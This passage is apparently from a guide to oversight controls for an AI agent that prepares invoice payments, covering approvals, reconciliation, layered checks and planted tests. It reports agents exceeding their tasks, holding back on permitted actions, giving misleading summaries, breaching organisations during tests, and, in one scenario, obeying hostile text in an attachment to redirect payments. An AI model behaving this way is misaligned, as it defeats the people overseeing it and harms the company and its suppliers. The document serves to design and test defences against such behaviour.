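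Habit may make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents in real software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell. Part of the rise could be justified, since the agents may have improved and the study had no measure of code quality. But the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

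Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that fatigue is only part of the problem, because people who let AI do their work gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. The paper draws on earlier research in aviation, medicine and programming rather than new experiments. Its remedies include rotating reviewers and adding deliberate friction at important decisions. Managers at the invoice company could also process a few invoices by hand each week so that they stay able to take over if the agent has to stop.

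Asking users for fewer approvals doesn't automatically lead to better decisions, but asking for too many does harm. Of 290 reports about agents' handling of files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without any prompts, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3 percent of those seven. When a model chose which ten actions to ask about, people approved 46.1 percent. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, received about 11 questions each, and approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions that reached them.

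That third group's rules decided few cases in advance. Of 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask and only 16 prohibited it from acting. Some participants may also have welcomed extras such as $12 travel insurance, which they were free to accept. A manager who approves supplier payments lacks that freedom because she, like the agent, must follow the statement of authority. The company should use that statement to decide as many cases as possible and reserve approval for cases that need judgment.

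### When the agent decides whether to ask

Everything so far assumes that the request reaches a person. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, the control can fail before anyone sees a screen. The share of unauthorized actions that approval stops is:

q × (1 − m)

Here q is the chance that the agent asks for approval, and m is the chance that the reviewer misses the error. If m is 30 percent, approval stops 70 percent of the unauthorized actions when a program forwards all of them to the reviewer, but only 35 percent when it relies on the agent to ask and the agent does so half the time.

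OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that the agent asked the user for confirmation in 91.0 percent of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. For critical actions such as completing a financial transaction, the figure was 100 percent. But an average over all relevant actions can overstate how often the agent asks before an unauthorized one. If the agent misclassifies an unauthorized action as authorized, it has no reason to ask. In OpenAI's harder tests of 2026, some unauthorized transactions still occurred under a confirmation policy.

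Newer research also found a gap between what models say they would do and what they do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether they should go ahead with proposed actions, ask the user or refuse, then gave them similar tasks with working tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act, and in one case the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. A vendor's demonstration in which the model correctly says that it would ask is therefore much weaker evidence than a test in which it has to act. The three models tested with explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly, which is another reason for a detailed statement of authority.

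Agents also ask when they don't need to. In scenarios where most of the three human judges would have let the agent act, the models held back 19 to 29 percent of the time. These rates are rough because the judges often disagreed. But models also struggle when they do need to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models completed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had all the facts, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to notice that something was missing and ask for it.

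The company can avoid most of this by letting the payment system decide what needs approval. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that policy define high-impact actions and tie them to specific tools, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent stop if an action is irreversible, costs more than a set amount, or seems too unlikely to succeed. A payment system can check the amount and the type of action without the agent's help. The agent's estimate of its own success can add requests for approval, but it should never remove one.

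### Reconciliation and reversal

Reconciliation finds errors after the fact by comparing the company's books with outside records, such as bank statements. An activity log does less than reconciliation, and Sure points out that a log can prove what happened without proving that anything would have stopped it.

Reconciliation and the daily cap limit the loss together:

largest loss = daily cap × working days until detection − money recovered

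With a daily cap of $100,000, the company could lose about $2 million over 20 working days if it checks payments only once a month. Checking every morning limits the loss to at most about $100,000 for an error that shows up in the comparison. A payment to a fraudster's account shows up only in the supplier's records, so the company should also ask its largest suppliers for weekly statements.

A difference that staff have found but not explained is still an open risk. Gong and colleagues recommend recording how old each difference is, when it must go to a more senior person, how much money the company has set aside for it, and who may write it off. If 1 percent of 200 daily payments produce a difference and each takes 20 minutes to explain, staff need 40 minutes a day for this work. Without a deadline, they may leave the difficult differences, which are the most likely to be fraud, until the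 end of the year.

An employee can restore an account number that was changed in error in a minute if the accounting system keeps the previous one. A payment is harder to recover because the company depends on the receiving bank and on the money still being there. An email containing another supplier's prices can't be taken back. The company should therefore assume it will recover nothing when it sets its caps. Because its annual loss tolerance is $50,000, a daily cap of $50,000 would be safer than one of $100,000.

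Reversing a payment can also be a mistake. If the payment was genuine, the supplier loses the money and may stop deliveries. An employee should use the bank's record, not the agent's account of what went wrong, to decide whether to reverse a payment.

### Shutdown with a manual fallback

Shutting down the agent prevents further errors, but suppliers still expect to be paid. If a clerk needs eight minutes per invoice, she can process 60 in an eight-hour day, so handling the agent's 200 daily invoices would take more than three clerks. One clerk could handle the 40 most urgent each day, but after a three-day shutdown 480 others would be waiting.

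A fallback of this size makes it easier for the owner to stop the agent on suspicion. If the owner is wrong, the company has delayed 160 ordinary invoices by a day. Without a fallback, the same mistake would delay all 200, including the ones deliveries depend on, so the owner would be tempted to wait for proof.

Gong and colleagues recommend defining the manual route before it is needed, including who may approve payments, what records they must keep, and how staff will reconcile those payments later. Otherwise, people will improvise during the shutdown, and the manual route may have fewer controls than the agent did. The bank's cap and the phone calls about new bank details should apply to manual payments too.

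### The US banks' measures

By November 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened the controls on their own AI agents. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed banking and industry sources, reports that they were reacting to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No bank had suffered a similar incident. The sources described these measures:

- narrower credentials, and more separation between agents and critical systems
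- limits on how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do
- passwords and activity records out of the agent's reach, so that it can't alter the evidence of its actions
- a review of the switches that disconnect a malfunctioning agent and identify any processes it has started
- tests of backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews

Some of these controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them. Several details come from a single source, and nobody has published figures on costs or results. The report is therefore better evidence of the banks' concerns than of which controls work. Most of the measures would work even if the model ignored its instructions and no reviewer was paying attention. The invoice company could use them too, for example by issuing the agent's credentials each morning and letting them expire in the evening.

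### Layers of protection

Engineers who design chemical plants and other hazardous processes describe safeguards as layers of protection, each of which catches part of what the earlier ones let through. If the layers fail independently, the company can multiply the shares that each one misses to find the share that gets past all of them.

Suppose the agent makes five unauthorized attempts a year, and three checks miss 10, 30 and 20 percent of them. All of these inputs are illustrative. The expected number of completed cases is:

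5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 a year

That would be one case every 33 years. But suppose all three checks rely partly on the agent's summary, and in 10 percent of attempts the summary is misleading enough to get past all of them. The checks are independent only for the other 90 percent:

5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.53 a year

The result is about 18 times higher, or one case every two years. Nearly all of it comes from the misleading summaries. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure, because several controls fail together for the same reason. The beta-factor model, which dates from the nuclear industry of the 1970s, is a simple way to include it. Beta is usually the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. Here, the corresponding figure is the share of attempts in which the summary causes every check to fail.

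The calculation assumes that the checks' miss rates apply only when the summary is sound. If the company had measured the best check's 10 percent miss rate across all attempts, that rate would already include attempts with misleading summaries, and the result would be 0.5 cases a year. The other two checks would catch nothing more, since every attempt that got past the best check would get past them too.

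This changes which improvement is worth paying for:

| Change to the three checks | Completed cases a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20 percent and relies on the same summary | 0.51 |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20 percent and uses only the original documents | 0.11 |
| Reduce the share of attempts with a misleading summary that defeats every check from 10 to 1 percent | 0.08 |

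A fourth reviewer who reads the same summary as the others adds almost no protection, even if she is as careful as they are. The dependency test on the process map shows where checks share an input like this. Checks can also fail together for a reason that isn't on the map, such as a deadline that makes everyone hurry.

At five attempts a year, even 0.53 cases is well within the company's tolerance of two. But the number of attempts is unknown. With 50 attempts, the calculation that assumes independent failures gives 0.3 cases, while the one that includes shared failures gives 5.3. A company that assumed independence would believe it was well within its tolerance when it was far beyond it. Shared failures are as hard to estimate as the model's error rate, so the company should not rely on multiplied probabilities alone. The daily cap limits the damage even if every check fails at once.

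### Delays, false alarms and simpler automation

Checks on rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of unauthorized payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of authorized ones. If five of 50,000 payments a year are unauthorized, it catches four or five and raises about 500 false alarms. Reviewing these at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours. Worse, staff learn to dismiss the alarms.

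*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the US food assistance program, assumes that 80 percent of flags point to real errors. To match that rate, the invoice company's program could wrongly flag only about one good payment a year. Exact rules, such as blocking payments to unverified accounts, can come close to this. Checks based on unusual patterns usually flag far more good payments, so they fit better where the volume is small, such as the 500 yearly changes of bank details.

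Products that seem equally accurate can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. At the invoice company, that would be 78 or 59 invoices a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends translating such percentages into the number of cases people must handle, since a company can't plan its staffing from a percentage alone.

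Review can also take up much of the time the agent saves. At eight minutes per invoice, clerks would need about 6,700 hours a year for 50,000 invoices. If a manager spends three minutes on each of the agent's invoices, approvals take 2,500 hours, more than a third of the saving. If she reviews only the 40 riskiest each day, they take 500 hours. The other 160 still go through the matching program and the bank's limits, but not her review. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable for small payments to long-standing suppliers.

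Simpler automation often works better than more review. If 70 percent of invoices arrive in a fixed electronic format and an ordinary program handles them, the agent is left with 60 invoices a day. A manager could check all 60 properly in three hours. If the agent's error rate per invoice stayed the same, expected unauthorized attempts would fall from 5 to 1.5 a year. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the remaining invoices are the irregular ones that lead agents to improvise.

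Ordinary programs also make mistakes, and they repeat them whenever the same input appears. But staff can usually trace each one to a specific rule and correct it permanently. The agent is worth its extra controls for tasks where nobody can write the rules in advance, such as handling a supplier's letter about a partial refund.

The controls can show where the agent is unnecessary. The company uses a separate text-recognition program to check the order number and amount that the agent reads. On invoices where that program is accurate enough to correct the agent, it could fill in the fields itself, and the agent would read only the invoices that the program can't read reliably.

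## Testing controls when failures are rare

If a company finds no unauthorized payments in a year, that is only weak evidence that its AI agent behaves well or that its controls work. The company has to test separately how often the agent attempts unauthorized actions and whether the controls stop them.

Suppose the example company processes its 50,000 invoices and finds nothing wrong. Either the agent attempted no unauthorized actions, so the controls remain untested, or it took one that nobody noticed, so the controls failed. The company's records look the same in both cases. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, therefore requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts.

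Blocked attempts are better evidence, but there are usually too few of them. A control might block all five attempts made in a year, but a control that misses 45 percent of attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

### What a clean record proves

If an error has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

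(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the team should solve the equation exactly.

| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
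|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a test of 300 invoices finds no errors, the agent's true error rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.9 percent, which would mean 450 unauthorized actions a year. The bound should therefore not be read as an estimate of the rate.

Auditors often test about 25 cases of a control that operates every day. If all 25 are clean, the control could still fail 11 percent of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a control backed up by several others, and under AS 2201 an effective control can have some deviations. But 25 clean cases are poor evidence that the phone call about new bank details is reliable. With 500 changes a year, an 11 percent failure rate would leave about 55 changes without a proper call.

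Small tests provide almost no evidence about very rare errors. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete a 520-trial test without an error 94.9 percent of the time. An agent that never errs would pass every time, so the test barely distinguishes the two.

Only invoices whose outcome somebody checked count as trials. If staff recheck 10 percent of the year's invoices and find nothing, n is 5,000 and the bound is 30 unauthorized actions a year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would mean checking 30,000 invoices by hand and finding nothing, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. Finding a single unauthorized action among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

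### Repeated runs of the same model

The team could reach 30,000 trials quickly by running 300 old invoices through the agent 100 times each. But these trials are not independent, because an agent that reads an invoice correctly once will probably read it correctly again. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula that Kaur applies to AI tests:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per invoice, and ρ measures how closely the results for the same invoice agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 900. Kaur describes this correction as rough, but repeated runs certainly make a clean result look stronger than it is.

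*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models five times on each of 15 tasks. Error margins that accounted for repeated attempts at the same task were typically about 1.5 times as wide as margins that treated every attempt as independent.

Failures also cluster within a task. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, scored each task with several checks. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7 percent of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in 13.8 percent of tasks, but it did so in 28.7 percent. Twelve of the 15 models showed systematic clustering. Some of this clustering occurs because some tasks are harder than others. Invoices also vary in difficulty, so a clean batch of easy ones is weak evidence about the next batch.

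Repeated runs are more useful for finding the invoices most likely to go wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each of a small set of requests was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the risk in a much larger set. Of its misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The invoice team could similarly run its most difficult invoices many times and look for any that fail in one run out of 50. The forecasts depend on the test requests resembling the live ones, so they would not cover a supplier's new template.

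Running more trials can't make up for unrepresentative invoices or a test that can't detect the problem. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the test first on a model known to have the fault. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The invoice team could try its test on an older set-up of the agent that staff know attached invoices to the wrong orders. If the test finds nothing there, a clean result for the new set-up is very little evidence that the fault is absent.

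### Automated controls in an audit

Auditors usually test automated controls less than manual ones, because a program doesn't get tired or forget a step. Under AS 2201, an auditor may accept an entirely automated control without repeating last year's specific tests if:

- the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and auditors continue to test them
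- the auditor confirms that the control has not changed since the last full test

The standard calls this benchmarking. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026 but leaves these rules unchanged.

Benchmarking suits a fixed payment limit. If the program rejects a payment of $50,001 and accepts one of $50,000, it will do the same tomorrow. The auditor still has to confirm that nobody has changed the limit, and repeat the full test from time to time. AS 2201 gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts that stops working once credits appear in the file. A payment limit could fail in a similar way if the company began paying in euros and the program compared only the numbers.

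Benchmarking doesn't suit a second AI model that checks the invoice agent's matches, even though this check is also fully automated. One correct answer doesn't show what the model will do next time, and the vendor may update the model without any change to the company's own software.

A seemingly minor setting can change how well the model works. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it could look up no figures, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. Each result comes from only 25 drafts, but the difference is large. An IT department that reduced the number of lookups to save money could make the control much less effective without changing the model.

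A company could ask the vendor to keep the model version fixed. This would prevent unexpected updates, but the model's checks would still miss some errors, and the company can only learn how many by testing a sample. It should therefore test the model's checks as it would test a clerk's, with cases spread over the year. It should also vary the tests, as auditors should under AS 2201, so that nobody can prepare for them.

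### Planted tests

In a planted test, the team puts a deliberately wrong transaction into the process to see which control catches it. The team can write the wrong payment draft itself instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave, so testing the controls takes much less work than testing the agent's behavior.

Suppose the agent attempts nothing unauthorized on 3,000 independent invoices. The upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000, or 50 attempts a year. If the controls then catch all of 150 independent planted transactions, the upper bound on the share they miss is 2 percent:

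50 × 0.02 = 1 completed action a year

The team can be at least 90 percent confident that both bounds hold, assuming the planted transactions are as hard to catch as the agent's real errors. To show the same thing from the agent's behavior alone, the team would need about 150,000 clean invoices.

Each planted item should reach the control under test without an earlier control removing it. The company could use these:

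| Planted item | Control under test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| A $60,000 payment to another account the company owns | The bank's limit | The bank rejects it, and the owner hears about it the same day |
| A draft with its delivery record missing | The matching program | The program refuses it, and a person receives the case |
| A draft that links an invoice to the wrong order | The manager's approval | The manager rejects it and names the wrong order |
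| A letter with new bank details, sent with a real supplier's consent | The phone call | The employee calls the number on file, and the supplier denies the change |
| A changed account number for an invented supplier, with no recorded call | The daily comparison | An employee reports it within one working day, and payments to that supplier stop within an hour |

The last column includes the response because detecting an error helps little if nobody acts on it. The team should run some tests on a Friday afternoon or while the owner is on holiday, and record when someone noticed the item and when someone stopped the payment.

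The team should also check how managers handle ordinary transactions, since a manager who rejects everything would catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 changes without one. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. A reviewing agent rejected 46 of them, but only 44 because of the planted defect. Most of its objections to the changes without a planted defect were also about real weaknesses, so the team should read each objection before counting it as a false alarm.

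Controls deserve separate tests for whether they catch missing information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were deletions. The combined result suggests that different systems can usefully check each other, but the study did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate as systems are combined.

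Planted errors reveal little if the process around them doesn't work properly. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in sets of audit documents and ran an early-stage AI system on them. They could not distinguish the results from those for clean documents, because faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the errors' effect. Before planting errors, the invoice team should confirm that ordinary invoices pass correctly from one step to the next.

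Suppose managers see 60 wrong drafts over a year, five a month. They reject 47, but two of those for unrelated reasons, so 45 count as caught and 15 as missed. The miss rate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 15 to 38 percent. In the failure analysis, the team had rated detection for an invoice attached to the wrong order at 5 to 7, based on two managers' estimates. The team can now use 4 to 5, which rules out the high priority that a 7 could have produced.

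The team should list the planted items before the test and calculate that rate from the list. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), one audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and the pass rate in another report included only the checks that produced a result. An invoice company with the same fault might report that its controls passed every test when half the tests never ran.

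### Safety and limits of planted tests

A planted payment must never become a real loss. The team should use invented suppliers whose bank accounts belong to the company, and add a final stop that doesn't depend on the control under test. For example, two people outside accounts payable could keep the list of planted items, and the payment system could hold anything on it just before the money leaves. The team should tell the bank, the legal department and the auditors about the tests in advance. Staff should remove the false entries before they close the month's books.

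Tests that expose the agent to hostile text should run in a closed copy of the system, without working email or payment connections. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models breached real organizations during cyber evaluations whose test environments were not properly closed.

Employees should know that planted items exist, but not when they will appear. Managers should not use the results in performance reviews. If a missed item can hurt someone's career, colleagues will warn each other, and the test will no longer measure how well employees catch these items without a warning.

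Planted tests cover only errors that somebody thought of. Litvak does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the invoice company has the same problem. The company can base some tests on its own past errors and ask someone from another department to design others. Staff who expect tests may also be more careful than usual, which is good for the company but makes the measured miss rate lower than it would be in a period without tests. Planted drafts also don't adapt after a refused payment, as a real fraudster can.

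### Reliance on AI output

Emett and colleagues define reliance as the case where "management depends on outputs generated by an AI system" for evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works in practice.

The definition also applies to the tests. Suppose the company asks an AI model to read the managers' reasons for rejecting planted drafts and count how many were right. The company relies on that model because it uses the count as evidence that the approval control works. It therefore has to keep the same records of the model and the sample as it would for a match approved from the agent's output alone. Under the guidance, the company should also record how staff resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence to support its conclusion about the control.

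If an employee reads the 47 reasons herself, the company doesn't rely on the model and can keep fewer records. Reading them at a minute each takes less time than documenting the model properly. For thousands of cases, the model may be worth the extra records.

Emett and colleagues call this a working definition and took it from recent industry discussions. It doesn't bind auditors, so a company that plans to rely on a model should ask its auditor early what evidence would be enough.

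### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the team tested. Emett and colleagues want significant changes, including those made by a vendor, to trigger a new assessment before they affect operations.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent may make errors on different invoices | Past invoices with both versions, and every control that uses the agent's output |
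| Prompt | Wording that prevents one error can cause another | Past invoices, especially those the new wording concerns |
| Tools | A new tool may offer another way to take the same action | Planted items that use the new tool |
| Access | The agent may now be able to do what it could only propose | Each forbidden operation, with the agent's credentials and an invented supplier |
| Volume | Rare errors become more frequent, and reviewers have less time | Planted drafts at the new workload |

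A change in volume is the easiest of these to overlook, because the agent itself hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues point out that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still fail when it handles far more requests. If the company buys a competitor and its volume rises to 200,000 invoices a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 20 unauthorized attempts instead of 5. AS 2201 also counts changes in volume and in the key people who perform a control as risk factors, so a new approver is another reason to repeat the test with planted drafts.

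A full retest after every small edit to the prompt would be too expensive, so the company can collect routine edits, test them together, and release them once a month. It also needs a way to notice updates that the vendor didn't announce, such as running the same 300 old invoices every week. If far more answers than usual differ from the week before, something has probably changed, though this check can't measure a rare error rate.

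### Three kinds of finding

The appropriate response to an unauthorized action depends on whether a control blocked it, staff caught it within tolerance after it was completed, or an outsider discovered it. The amount lost is a poor way to rank these incidents. Under AS 2201, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and on how large the misstatement could be, even if none has occurred.

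The standard calls a missing or badly designed control a deficiency in design. A deficiency in operation occurs when a well-designed control does not work as planned, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or skill.

The agent misreads a faint scan and tries to prepare a $70,000 payment for a $7,000 invoice. The payment system blocks the draft because it exceeds the $50,000 limit. The control worked, so there is no deficiency yet, but the attempt counts toward the five attempts a quarter that trigger a review.

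The cause still needs attention, since the limit caught this error only because the amount was so large. If the agent read a $700 invoice as $7,000, the payment would fall under the limit, and only the matching program or a manager could stop it. The team adds a row to the failure analysis for amounts that are wrong by a factor of ten. It rates severity at 9, because the overpayment would exceed the annual loss tolerance, and occurrence at about 3, based on one case a year. It rates detection at 2 to 4 until it has planted several smaller errors of the same kind.

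A supplier sends a second bill for an order the company has already paid. The agent attaches it to another open order, and the company pays $18,400. The next day, an employee rechecking a sample of paid invoices sees the wrong order number. Within two hours, she asks the bank to recall the payment, and the money comes back. The company has used one of the two completed unauthorized payments it tolerates in a year, and none of its loss tolerance.

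The text-recognition program should have caught the error by reading the order number separately. It could not read the scan, and the system treated the blank result as agreement. This is a deficiency in design, and the fix is to send every blank result to a person. The manager who approved the payment also missed the error, and the planted tests had shown that such misses were fairly common.

The discovery was partly luck, because rechecking one payment in ten would miss nine out of ten such errors. The team therefore searches every earlier payment for blank results. It keeps the severity rating at 6. The planted drafts all had clear scans, so the team widens the detection rating from 4–5 to 4–7 until it has repeated the test with poor scans.

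A supplier calls to ask why it has not received its last two payments. Three weeks earlier, the agent had followed hostile instructions in an attachment and used the forgotten import tool to overwrite the supplier's account number. Two payments of $50,000 each went to a fraudster, and the bank recovers $30,000. The net loss of $70,000 and the time to detection both exceed the company's tolerances. The change also broke the company's rule against changing bank details without a recorded call.

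The team finds two causes. The import tool gave the agent access it should not have had, which is a deficiency in design. The daily comparison of changed account numbers with recorded calls would have caught the change the next day, but it had stopped running after a software update, which is a deficiency in operation. Staff did not notice that it had stopped because they receive no warnings on a normal day either.

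The owner suspends payment preparation and reports to the audit committee, while the legal department checks which reporting deadlines apply. Staff compare every account number with the last verified one, since other changes may have gone unnoticed. If the company is listed, its auditor will consider all the payments the agent could have redirected, not only the two it did. The bank's daily cap could make the deficiency less severe, but only if the cap is low enough to prevent a material error.

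The three findings change the failure analysis as follows:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amount wrong by a factor of ten | 9 (new row) | 3 | 2–4 | High |
| An invoice attached to the wrong order | 6, unchanged | 4–6, unchanged | From 4–5 to 4–7 | From medium to medium or high |
| An overwritten account number | 9, unchanged | From 2 to 3 | From 5 to 10 | High, unchanged |

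The blocked attempt has a high priority, although it caused no loss, because severity comes first in the company's rules. For the overwritten account number, the detection score stays at 10 until the comparison is running again and has caught a planted change. The company also needs a daily message confirming that the comparison ran, so that staff can tell a clean result from a missing one.
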